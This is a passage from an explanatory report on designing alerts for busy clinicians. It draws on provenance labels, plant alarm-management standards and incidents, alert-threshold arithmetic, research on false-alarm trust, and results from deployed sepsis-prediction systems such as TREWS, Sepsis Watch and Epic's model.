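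The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still ended the source attributes. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from removing the labels. GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

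According to Nonalgorithmic, one of ONC's reasons for the change was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that clinicians at the bedside were never the labels' main readers. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) makes the same argument and describes the labels mainly as a tool for hospital staff who buy software and check its compliance.

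A nurse with 90 seconds can't use a link to 31 attributes, so ONC has good reason not to count it as protection at the bedside. But the test for "patient group without validation" requires a list of the groups the model was validated on, and the source attributes were one place to get it. From 28 December, hospitals will have to ask for that list. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital can probably insist on this, but a small one may struggle to.

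### Content credentials

People also decide within seconds whether to believe a photograph or video. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021, has a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. This history, which C2PA calls a content credential, can include the camera or program that made the file, the edits, and whether anyone used generative AI. The signature covers a fingerprint of the file, so if someone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

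C2PA's design guidance spreads this information over four levels: a small mark showing that a history exists, a short summary, a detailed view, and full data for forensic investigators. This keeps the record one step away, as the reduction procedure also requires. But viewers have to open the summary to learn whether anything in the history is concerning. A label such as "made from two photographs" would be far more useful to a hurried person than an icon.

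In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues had 595 people in the US and UK judge posts in a simulated social media feed. Provenance histories often made people doubt deceptive posts, especially when the histories showed that someone had combined several images into one.

The researchers also showed some histories as incomplete or invalid, which lowered people's trust in the posts and sometimes led them to disbelieve honest ones. A history can be incomplete for innocent reasons, such as an editing program that doesn't support the standard. Hospital data has many similar gaps, so a vague warning like "history incomplete" could well lead a nurse to dismiss a true alert. "Lactate 9 h old" is less likely to do this, because the nurse can work out how much of the advice depends on that result.

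### Tracing an answer to its training data

When the decision aid is a language model, its answers also depend on its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system that searches a model's entire training data for matches to its answers while the user waits. The system covers the Allen Institute for AI's models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

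The search is fast because the system sorts the training data in advance, ordering every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a passage, it looks up where the passage would fall in this order and compares it with the two neighbouring entries. It does this for every starting point in the answer at once. Then it keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten excerpts for each, and ranks the sources by how relevant they seem to the whole exchange.

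On 98 real conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the system took 4.46 seconds on average, but a person needs much longer to use the results. The system keeps one match for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average answer, and could fetch as many as 230 excerpts of 80 tokens each. At four words a second, each excerpt takes about 15 seconds to read, and all 230 would take nearly an hour, though the system merges some of them. The top-ranked source is often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o gave these sources an average relevance score of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3.

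Liu and colleagues warn against treating matched sources as the cause of an answer or as support for it. A false answer may match a false sentence that the training data took from an unreliable website. The system also misses paraphrases because it finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and found that it did well on passages of seven tokens but was ineffective beyond 15, since each new name breaks the match.

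So tracing suits an investigator who has a few hours to find out where a model might have picked up a dangerous dose. It can't help the response nurse within 15 seconds. It also requires searching the full training data, which hospitals using commercial models usually can't do. For them, a link to the guideline or ward note that the software gave the model with the question is more useful, because the nurse can check it and the hospital controls it.

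### When there is no warning

If a system shows only exceptions, people may read the absence of a warning as "all is well". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings at all. In a second experiment, on which headlines people would share, marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because readers could then tell that unmarked headlines had not been checked.

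In the sepsis example, 49% of the alerts without a stale blood test were true, compared with 45% of all alerts. A nurse who took the absence of a data warning as confirmation of sepsis would be wrong about half the time. The data checks detect a few known faults in the record and miss those that leave no trace, such as a blood sample with another patient's name on it. The model can also be wrong about a patient whose data is perfect.

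The tests can also fail because a clock is wrong, a program crashes, or the list of validated patient groups is out of date. The same problem can cause both a fault and the failure of the test that should catch it. For example, a network problem that delays new blood results can also stop the software from reading their times, so the warnings may disappear when the results are oldest.

For this reason the alert should always show one of three things in the same place:

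| What happened | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| The tests ran and found nothing that matters | "Reading times checked 14:10" |
| The tests ran and found an exception | "Lactate 9 h old, repeat it" |
| The tests did not run, or did not finish | "Reading times not checked" |

The wording is deliberately narrow because "Data OK" would suggest that someone had vouched for the values, when the software has only compared some times with some limits. "Not checked" should be the default, and the software should replace it only after receiving a fresh result. If "checked" were the default, a crashed program would leave it on the screen indefinitely. The light at Three Mile Island had a related weakness, because the panel looked the same whether the valve had shut or had only lost the power holding it open.

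The hospital can also check that the tests themselves work. Once an hour, the software could run an invented patient with a nine-hour-old lactate result through the same program, away from the real alerts. If the program doesn't return an exception, every screen should switch to "not checked" until someone has found the fault.

All this takes about a second to read per alert, and the nurse needs to know what to do with each message. When the message is "Reading times not checked", the nurse should look at the times on the graphs, which might take five seconds. If it appears on every third alert, staff will soon stop looking, so the hospital should repair the tests before it relies on them. The hospital also has to decide how often a warning must be right to deserve the nurse's attention, a question plant engineers have faced with alarms for decades.

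## Deciding when to interrupt: lessons from plant alarms

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at an oil refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff struggled with the plant for about five hours before part of it exploded. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or one every 2.4 seconds.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. A drum on the way to the flare filled with liquid, its outlet pipe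 failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

The alarms made this harder to see. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, reports that most of the system's 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, although many were only informational. The operators missed the liquid building up in the drum. Answering the alarms faster would not have corrected the valve reading. HSE also criticised the screens for giving no proper overview of the process. An overview might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving.

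HSE's investigators recommended that safety-critical alarms stand out from the rest and that operators get no more alarms than they can monitor. They also wanted plants to be safe even if nobody responded to an alarm.

### A response for every alarm

HSE then published a survey of 15 chemical and power plants and 96 control-room operators, which found similar problems across industry. The alarm guide EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, was based largely on that survey. The standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and IEC 62682 came later.

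The central rule in this work is that every alarm must need a response. A signal with no defined response may belong on a status screen or in a log, but it should not interrupt anyone. HSE adds that the alarm must come early enough for the operator to carry out the response. Teams apply the rule by writing down the cause, consequence, action and time limit for each alarm, which engineers call rationalisation.

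Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, engineers at Solvay, describe operators at the company's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, who faced three or four pages of old alarms, most of them marked "critical" by default. The alarm horn had been off since the plant opened, and operators sometimes failed to notice that important equipment had shut down.

The team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours each time. That is at most 66 hours, or about 26 seconds per alarm, so they presumably dealt with many similar alarms together. The alarm load fell by 84%, and the plant turned the horn back on. Operators can now call up the written cause, consequence, action and time limit when an alarm sounds. Scofield and colleagues do not report how quickly or correctly operators respond, so it is unclear whether operators' decisions improved.

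### The targets and the evidence for them

Engineers check an alarm system against a few numbers. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects them from the standards:

| Measure, per operator's desk | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms | About 1 in ten minutes | More than 2 in ten minutes |
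| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The 1% target allows about 14 minutes of flooding a day. At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes.

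Many plants miss the targets on ordinary days. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia normally got 300 to 400. Investigators of an incident there before the plant's disastrous 1998 explosion counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives the industry average as two to four alarms every ten minutes.

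The targets rest mainly on experience and plausible reasoning. The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, act, and see the reading recover. The 80/15/5 split reflects the idea that a high-priority alarm gets attention only if it is rare, but the exact figure of 5% is arbitrary. In a 2016 engineering dissertation, Hills found high priority being used at five to six times the standard's limit.

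Numbers like these can seem more certain over time as their original caveats are dropped. EEMUA 191 also recommends a questionnaire in which operators rate how useful each alarm was, with a target score below 2.0. The HSE report that introduced the questionnaire called its scoring weights "fairly arbitrary", and the first edition of EEMUA 191 said the target came from industrial experience rather than theory. Neither caveat appears in the third edition, published in 2013.

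Atkinson tested the questionnaire by having operators rate the same alarms in a plant simulator. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated 23 in another. Their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8 before relying on such ratings.

The alarm-rate targets do not have that problem, because anyone can count alarms. But counting them does not show how many an operator can handle, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust the figures to their own work. A hospital would have to start from how long a nurse takes to deal with one alert.

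### Writing the response in advance

The written response to an alarm is an explanation that somebody prepares before the event, with time to think and with experienced staff in the room. For the alert in the invented hospital, it might read:

| Field | Written response |
|---|---|
| Likely causes | Infection, bleeding, or a loose sensor |
| How to check | Compare the latest breathing rate and blood pressure with the last few hours |
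| If nobody acts | The patient may need intensive care by evening |
| Action | Go to the bedside. If a reading looks wrong, phone the ward for a new one first |
| Time to respond | Decide within 90 seconds and set off within 15 minutes |
| If the nurse is busy | After 15 minutes, the alert passes to the doctor on call |

These entries total about 65 words and take about 16 seconds to read, but the nurse has only 15 seconds for any explanation. The nurse should learn them in training and be able to open them from the alert. The 15 seconds can then go to what differs between patients, such as "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since 08:00, see graph."

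To fill in the table, the hospital also has to settle some questions. The 90 seconds covers only the decision, so the hospital has to choose a separate limit for how soon the nurse sets off. It also has to decide what happens when the nurse is already at another bedside. If the team cannot agree on an action for some group of patients, such as those who have chosen only comfort care, the software should not alert the nurse about them.

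The hospital also has to decide how far to rely on the response. HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, applies the stricter standard for automatic safety systems to a plant that counts on an operator's response to cut the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten. A factor of ten means the response fails one time in ten. Atkinson notes that safety studies often assume this figure without real justification.

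Suppose the nurse responds properly to nine alerts in ten, and the model flags 12 of the 16 patients who deteriorate each day. The alerts would then help about 11 of the 16. The other five would depend on the ward staff's ordinary checks, so buying the model would not justify cutting those checks.

### Where to set the alert level

The hospital chooses the risk score at which the model interrupts the nurse. Lowering that threshold raises the model's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, but reduces its specificity, the share of other patients it does not flag.

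At a low alert level, suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 90%. The model flags 80% of the 16 deteriorating patients, or 12.8, and 10% of the other 384, or 38.4. That makes about 51 alerts a day, of which 25% are true. Here are the results for that level, for a high one, and for one in between that matches the 12 correct and 19 false alerts used earlier:

| Alert level | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | Share true | Deteriorating patients missed |
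|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 90% | 51 | 25% | 3.2 |
| Middle | 75% | 95% | 31 | 38% | 4.0 |
| High | 60% | 97% | 21 | 45% | 6.4 |

The alerts added by moving from the middle level to the low one fail the nine-to-one rule, which sends the nurse whenever the risk is above 10%. The move adds 20 alerts a day and catches 0.8 more patients, so only 4% of the added alerts are true. That is the same as the rate among all 400 patients, so the nurse could do as well by visiting 20 patients at random. All three levels pass the rule on average, with 25% of alerts true even at the low one, but the low level's average includes the alerts the middle level already gives.

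Moving from the high alert level to the middle one adds ten alerts, of which 24% are true, which makes it much more worthwhile than moving from the middle to the low. Someone who compared only the high and low levels would narrowly prefer the low one, which catches 3.2 more patients with 27 more false alerts. So a hospital should ask the supplier for results at many alert levels and compare what each step adds.

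Time is the other cost. Suppose the nurse goes to every alert, and that deciding takes a minute and a half, a needless visit ten minutes and a necessary one 40 minutes:

| Minutes a day | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 77 | 47 | 32 |
| Needless visits | 384 | 192 | 115 |
| Necessary visits | 512 | 480 | 384 |
| Total | 973 (16 hours) | 719 (12 hours) | 531 (9 hours) |
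| Average wait before the nurse turns to an alert | 29 | 16 | 10 |

The last row uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random around the clock and that the nurse deals with them in order. At the low level, the average alert waits nearly half an hour before the 90 seconds begin. The model catches 0.8 more patients there than at the middle level, but the 12 it would have caught anyway wait 13 minutes longer for help. Even at the middle level, the average wait is longer than the 15 minutes in the written response, so one nurse could not keep to it.

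### When alerts arrive together

Hospital alerts probably do not arrive at random, because ward staff tend to measure vital signs at set times. If a quarter of the day's alerts came in the hour after the morning round, the nurse would get 13 alerts in that hour at the low level, which would take about four hours to deal with. The middle level would produce eight alerts and about three hours of work, and the high level five alerts and a little over two hours.

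Thirteen alerts in an hour is far below the plant definition of a flood, and the low level's 51 alerts a day are about a third of the 144 that the plant target allows. The nurse is still overwhelmed, because each alert takes an average of 19 minutes and usually requires a walk, while a plant operator can often respond from a chair. Even one alert every 20 minutes would leave the nurse almost no time for anything else.

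Staggering rounds so that wards measure vital signs at different times might help more than any change to the screen, and adding a second response nurse during the busiest hours might too. If alerts still pile up, the software should list waiting patients by risk instead of by when their alerts arrived, since a newer alert may be more urgent.

### False alarms and lost trust

People who get many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on this effect, with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked the quality of containers passing by. When it raised an alarm, the students could send the container for reworking or let it through,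 but they could not inspect it.

For every participant, the alarm system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were bad, so the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) ranged from 10% to 90%. When it was 70% or 90%, 16 of the 21 participants responded to almost every alarm. When it was 50% or lower, 16 of 35 ignored more than 90% of alarms, and most of the others ignored some.

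Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in that experiment. A wrong decision lost as many points as a right one earned, so nobody could gain by responding when most alarms were false, and ignoring them left more time for ordering chemicals. In the hospital, where a missed patient matters far more than a wasted visit, the same habit would be dangerous. If the nurse answered every alert at the high level but fewer than three in four at the low level, the low level would help fewer patients, even though the model is more sensitive there.

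The positive predictive value can also fall while the model stays the same. On a quiet day with eight deteriorating patients instead of 16, only 14% of the alerts at the low level would be true. Staff might mistakenly conclude that the model has got worse, but they would be right to give its alerts less weight.

In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. The benefit depended on how much other work they had, but not on how much effort a check took. The breathing-rate graph beside the alert should therefore build more trust than a promise that the model is accurate, though perhaps less in the hour after the morning round.

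Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found the same tendency. As the positive predictive value rose, people checked fewer alarms and followed more of them unchecked. So an alert that is nearly always right brings a different risk, that nobody will look at the graph when a loose sensor sets off a false alarm.

Some hospital staff override most of the alerts they get, as the section on displays in practice describes.

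### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

Designers often cite a rule that an aid that is less than about 70% reliable does more harm than good. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who compared people working with imperfect automation and people working alone. Reliability here means the share of the aid's outputs, including its silences, that are right.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their estimate of the break-even point was similar, at 65%, with a wide plausible range of 39% to 72%. They also looked for a break-even positive predictive value, but found no reliable relationship between positive predictive value and people's performance. So neither review supports a rule that 70% of alerts must be true.

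Reliability is also a poor measure when the event is rare. By this definition, the hospital model is 90% reliable at the low alert level and 96% at the high one, far above any of these limits, but most of its alerts are false at both levels. A model that never raised an alert would also be 96% reliable.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the whole plausible range for the break-even point when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored as successes, and below the whole range when they didn't.

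Weak aids rarely helped in other experiments either. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to detect a signal, while one that was 60% reliable did not. A weak aid does harm mainly when people give it more weight than it deserves.

Wickens and Dixon also included only studies in which people had all the raw data and could do the task without the aid. The response nurse, however, cannot watch 400 patients. Without the model, nobody would be looking at most of them between rounds, so alerts that are right one time in four could still be a clear improvement. That benefit has to be weighed against the nurse's time.

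### Alerts with more than one level

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, but a likelihood alarm has several levels that depend on how probable the problem is. Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two kinds in 2014, with participants who were also doing another task. Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more, followed it more often, and did better at both tasks. Being able to check alarms against the raw data improved their performance on the alarm task with either kind. But checking hurt their other work only with the ordinary alarm, presumably because the likelihood alarm let them save their checks for the uncertain alarms.

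Confidence labels in the vehicle task did much less, perhaps because those students had only one task and gained little from knowing where to look first. Schuler found that people adapted to an alarm only slightly faster when told how likely it was to be right. Like the confidence labels, these likelihood levels are most useful when they change what people should do.

The three alert levels in the hospital example can be turned into a graded alert of this kind:

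| Risk score | Patients a day | Share who deteriorate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high level | 21 | 45% | The response nurse gets an alert |
| Between the high and middle levels | 10 | 24% | The ward nurse gets a request to repeat the vital signs |
| Between the middle and low levels | 20 | 4% | The patient appears on a list for the next round |

If the repeated vital signs always identified the right patients, the response nurse would have about 10.5 hours of work a day instead of 12, and the average wait would fall from 16 minutes to 14. Real readings would sort patients less accurately, and the ward nurses would have ten extra requests a day. Many patients would still wait longer than 15 minutes, so the graded alert helps but does not replace a second response nurse.

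More levels are not necessarily better. The nurse has to remember what each one means, and a fourth would need a fourth action.

### Grouping and suppressing alarms

The count of 51 alerts holds only if the software interrupts the nurse once for each patient. If it recalculated every score every five minutes and raised an alert each time a patient was above the level, one patient could produce 12 alerts an hour. Plant engineers have the same trouble with "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off as a reading moves back and forth across its limit. They usually add a deadband, so that the alarm starts at one value and clears only at a safer one. The hospital could raise an alert when a patient's risk reaches 20% and allow another only after it has fallen below 15%.

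A second method is to suppress alarms that make no sense in the current situation. At the Solvay plant, a low-pressure alarm on a pump now sounds only when the pump is running, because turning the pump off always lowers the pressure. Likewise, the hospital software could hold back alerts for patients in the operating theatre, where an anaesthetist is already watching them.

The software may be wrong about the situation. If nobody records that the patient has returned to the ward, the alerts stay off just when complications are likely. The software should therefore suppress alerts only while it can confirm the situation, for example from new readings sent by a monitor in the operating theatre.

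Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time while they deal with the cause. A nurse who has just seen a patient could shelve that patient's alerts for an hour, though a further rise in risk should still trigger a new one. Without this option, people find cruder ways to suppress alarms. The silent horn at Solvay suppressed every alarm, including the ones that mattered, with no time limit.

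Grouping combines alarms that share a cause into one. If the network fails and 60 patients' readings go missing, the software should send one message to the technicians instead of 60 alerts to the nurse. It should also give the wards a list of the patients nobody is monitoring. Hills estimated that targeted suppression could cut plant alarm rates by about 30%, so these methods are useful but usually won't fix a system whose alert threshold is far too low.

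### Summaries by language models

Grouping rules work only for causes that someone foresaw, but a language model might be able to summarise a flood of alarms with an unfamiliar cause. If each alarm were ten words long, one person would have needed about eleven and a half minutes to read the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, slightly longer than the operators had. A 25-word summary would have taken about six seconds to read.

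Recent work has mostly approached this from the engineering side. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes a 2025 test in which GPT-4o turned sensor values from a reactor testbed into advice for operators. The model correctly quoted readings such as the control rod position and suggested steps such as moving the rods 5% at a time, with 30-second pauses. The paper concludes that this reduces operators' mental load, but the checks it describes cover only the model's text, not the effect on operators. Accurate advice can still take too long to read or draw attention away from a more urgent alarm.

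*From Detection to Action* (2026) cites alarm floods as one reason for giving plants more autonomy. It uses language model agents to choose control actions when equipment fails, which reduces the operator's role instead of making it easier. That may be the better approach for a fault that develops in seconds. But then the agents have to meet the standards for automatic protection, and an operator's approval should not count as a safeguard unless the operator has time to check the action properly.

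A model summarizing the state of the plant at Milford Haven could also have taken the false "valve open" reading as fact and written a clear, calm and wrong account. To avoid this, it would have had to compare the reading with the flows into and out of the vessel, which an ordinary program or a well-designed overview screen could also do.

Summaries also go out of date quickly. During the six seconds an operator spent reading, two or three more alarms would have arrived. If the model rewrote its text for each one, the operator would have to keep starting again. A more practical design would update the summary at fixed intervals, show the time of the last update, and display the few safety-critical alarms separately in their original wording, so the model cannot leave them out.

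## What happened when such displays were put to work

Hospitals, emergency call centres, payment companies and software developers have given busy people decision aids, and some have published what happened. Logs and patient records show what people did, which can be quite different from what they told interviewers they paid attention to.

### TREWS: measured results

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for sepsis with the company Bayesian Health, according to AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. TREWS puts an icon in the doctor's list of patients, without paging anyone or opening a pop-up. Clicking the icon opens a page of the readings the model used, with stars beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each reading with the average value for all patients and measuring how much the predicted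 risk changes. The doctor then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at five hospitals, who had hours to respond, recorded a judgement on 89% of 31,591 alerts over two years, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. It gives the usual response rate for such systems as 6% to 45% of alerts.

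The published counts also give a rough hit rate and correct rejection rate. Doctors confirmed 71% of the alerts they judged for patients whom an automatic check of the records later classed as having sepsis, and declined to confirm about 75% of those for other patients. The automatic check makes mistakes too, so some of the doctors' apparent errors may have been correct judgements.

Patients did better when doctors confirmed the alert within three hours. Their first antibiotic order came almost two hours earlier than other patients'. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that among 6,877 patients, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower for those with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14% of them died, compared with about 18% of the others.

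The difference cannot all be credited to TREWS, because doctors chose which alerts to confirm and so the two groups of patients differed from the start. Doctors more often dismissed true alerts on patients who lacked the usual symptoms or were severely ill in other ways, and those patients might have done worse whatever the screen showed. Doctors also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night, when fewer staff may have been available to treat patients. The researchers adjusted for differences like these, but only as far as the records captured them.

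The study linked prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts to better results, but every patient in the comparison had an alert, so there was no group whose doctors worked without the system. Several of the researchers, as well as Johns Hopkins, have a financial interest in Bayesian Health.

### TREWS: what clinicians said they trusted

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They had little time to explore extra features such as the stars, and they didn't think understanding the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision.

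They had other reasons to trust it. They had watched it work on different kinds of patients, a colleague or head of department had recommended it, and they could question the development team and ask for changes. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and validate the model, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. The doctor could settle this question about model provenance once, well before any alert.

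They also trusted what they could see for themselves at the bedside. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before it raised an alert. This gave up some of the early warning a predictive model is meant to give, but a doctor who went to look would find something. I would guess that waiting for a sign did more for adoption than the stars did, though nobody compared the two.

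The interviews are limited because the clinicians were volunteers and worked at a hospital where the system had already caught on. Staff at a hospital where it had failed might have complained about the missing explanations.

### Sepsis Watch: nurses who relay the alert

At Duke University Hospital, nurses relay a sepsis model's warnings to emergency doctors. The hospital's Sepsis Watch application shows each emergency patient as a coloured card: black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, then red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk. It gives no reasons for the colour. Rapid response nurses, who work elsewhere in the hospital, watch the cards on a tablet. For a black or red card, a nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up on the "bundle", the set of tests and treatments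 that US hospitals are supposed to complete within a few hours.

This moves most of the reading to the nurse, who has more time and can spend several minutes on the chart so that the doctor needs only a short conversation. The nurse can also give the doctor details to check, which a card's colour doesn't provide. One nurse described opening a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that somebody had looked at the chart.

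For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses thought the model was accurate, and the project team had given them data on its success. The doctors were less convinced. They had seen it miss patients who went on to intensive care, and several asked for feedback on cases the model had caught and they had missed.

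Some doctors also resented the calls. One called them "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when they brought no new information. A doctor who was resuscitating a patient might be out of reach for an hour or two. Nurses felt uncomfortable calling about a high-risk patient with little in the chart, and often waited for more results. By waiting, Duke's nurses gave up some of the early warning, as the TREWS developers had deliberately done in their design.

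One doctor noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to lead to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If that was right, the alert partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. A short line such as "score rose after your blood culture order" would have shown this, and the doctor could have given the alert less weight.

*Sepsis Watch™*, an account by Duke's own innovation institute (DIHI), reports that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the six-month pilot from its average over the previous two years. Nurses were reminding doctors about the bundle throughout, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model. A hospital that bought the software without assigning the nurses should not expect the same result.

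The model itself seems to work well at other hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on past records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. At the four sites, it had a 91% to 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without. This measure is called the AUROC, and 50% is no better than guessing. The test measured how well the model ranked patients and did not include Duke's phone calls.

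### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, supplied a widely used sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model's scores on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 63%. The model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

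Doctors would also have learned little from the alerts. The model flagged 6,971 patients, but only 183 of them, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had failed to treat in time, so no wording could have made the alerts worth reading carefully.

Like Sepsis Watch, the Epic model may have relied on doctors' suspicions. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes a later evaluation in which the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% when researchers used only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe credits TREWS's better results largely to the clinicians who helped design it. That is plausible, but Mirugwe acknowledges that the systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

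Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives an AUROC range of 47% to 83%. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that need it most.

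### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 82% to 92%, a large improvement. But alerts were frequent, most were still false, and the results still differed between hospitals. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence alerts. In April 2026, Vaidya quoted an Epic spokesperson as saying that Epic already advises its customers to validate and customise its models.

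In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its continuous sepsis monitor, a commercial product related to TREWS and the first of its kind to get clearance. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment for it.

Other hospitals have measured what happened to patients after they switched an alert on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER, a model that sends a pop-up to nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego. The model labels doubtful cases indeterminate and raises no alarm for them. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* gives the results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of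 patients to an alert or to usual care.

| System | Comparison | Result | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Alert confirmed within three hours, or not | Deaths 3.3 points lower | Doctors confirmed the clearer cases |
| Sepsis Watch | Pilot and the two years before | Bundle compliance doubled | Nurses reminded doctors |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | Deaths 1.9 points lower, bundle compliance 5 points higher | Anything else that changed in those years |
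| Thai trial | Random assignment | 68% had antibiotics within an hour, against 60% | Fewest, because of the random assignment |

The Thai result is the most trustworthy of the four, but the most modest, since it concerns the speed of treatment rather than survival. Only three of the 11 studies in Al-Juhani and colleagues' review measured any effect on care.

A 2026 study describes a case similar to the invented hospital. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses Epic's Deterioration Index to predict which patients will get worse, and it began sending the alerts straight to its rapid response teams. Deaths were 18% lower with the automatic alerts (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The teams also went out more often (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with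 lower mortality*). The extra visits may be why deaths were lower, in which case the hospital group benefited from having enough staff to make them.

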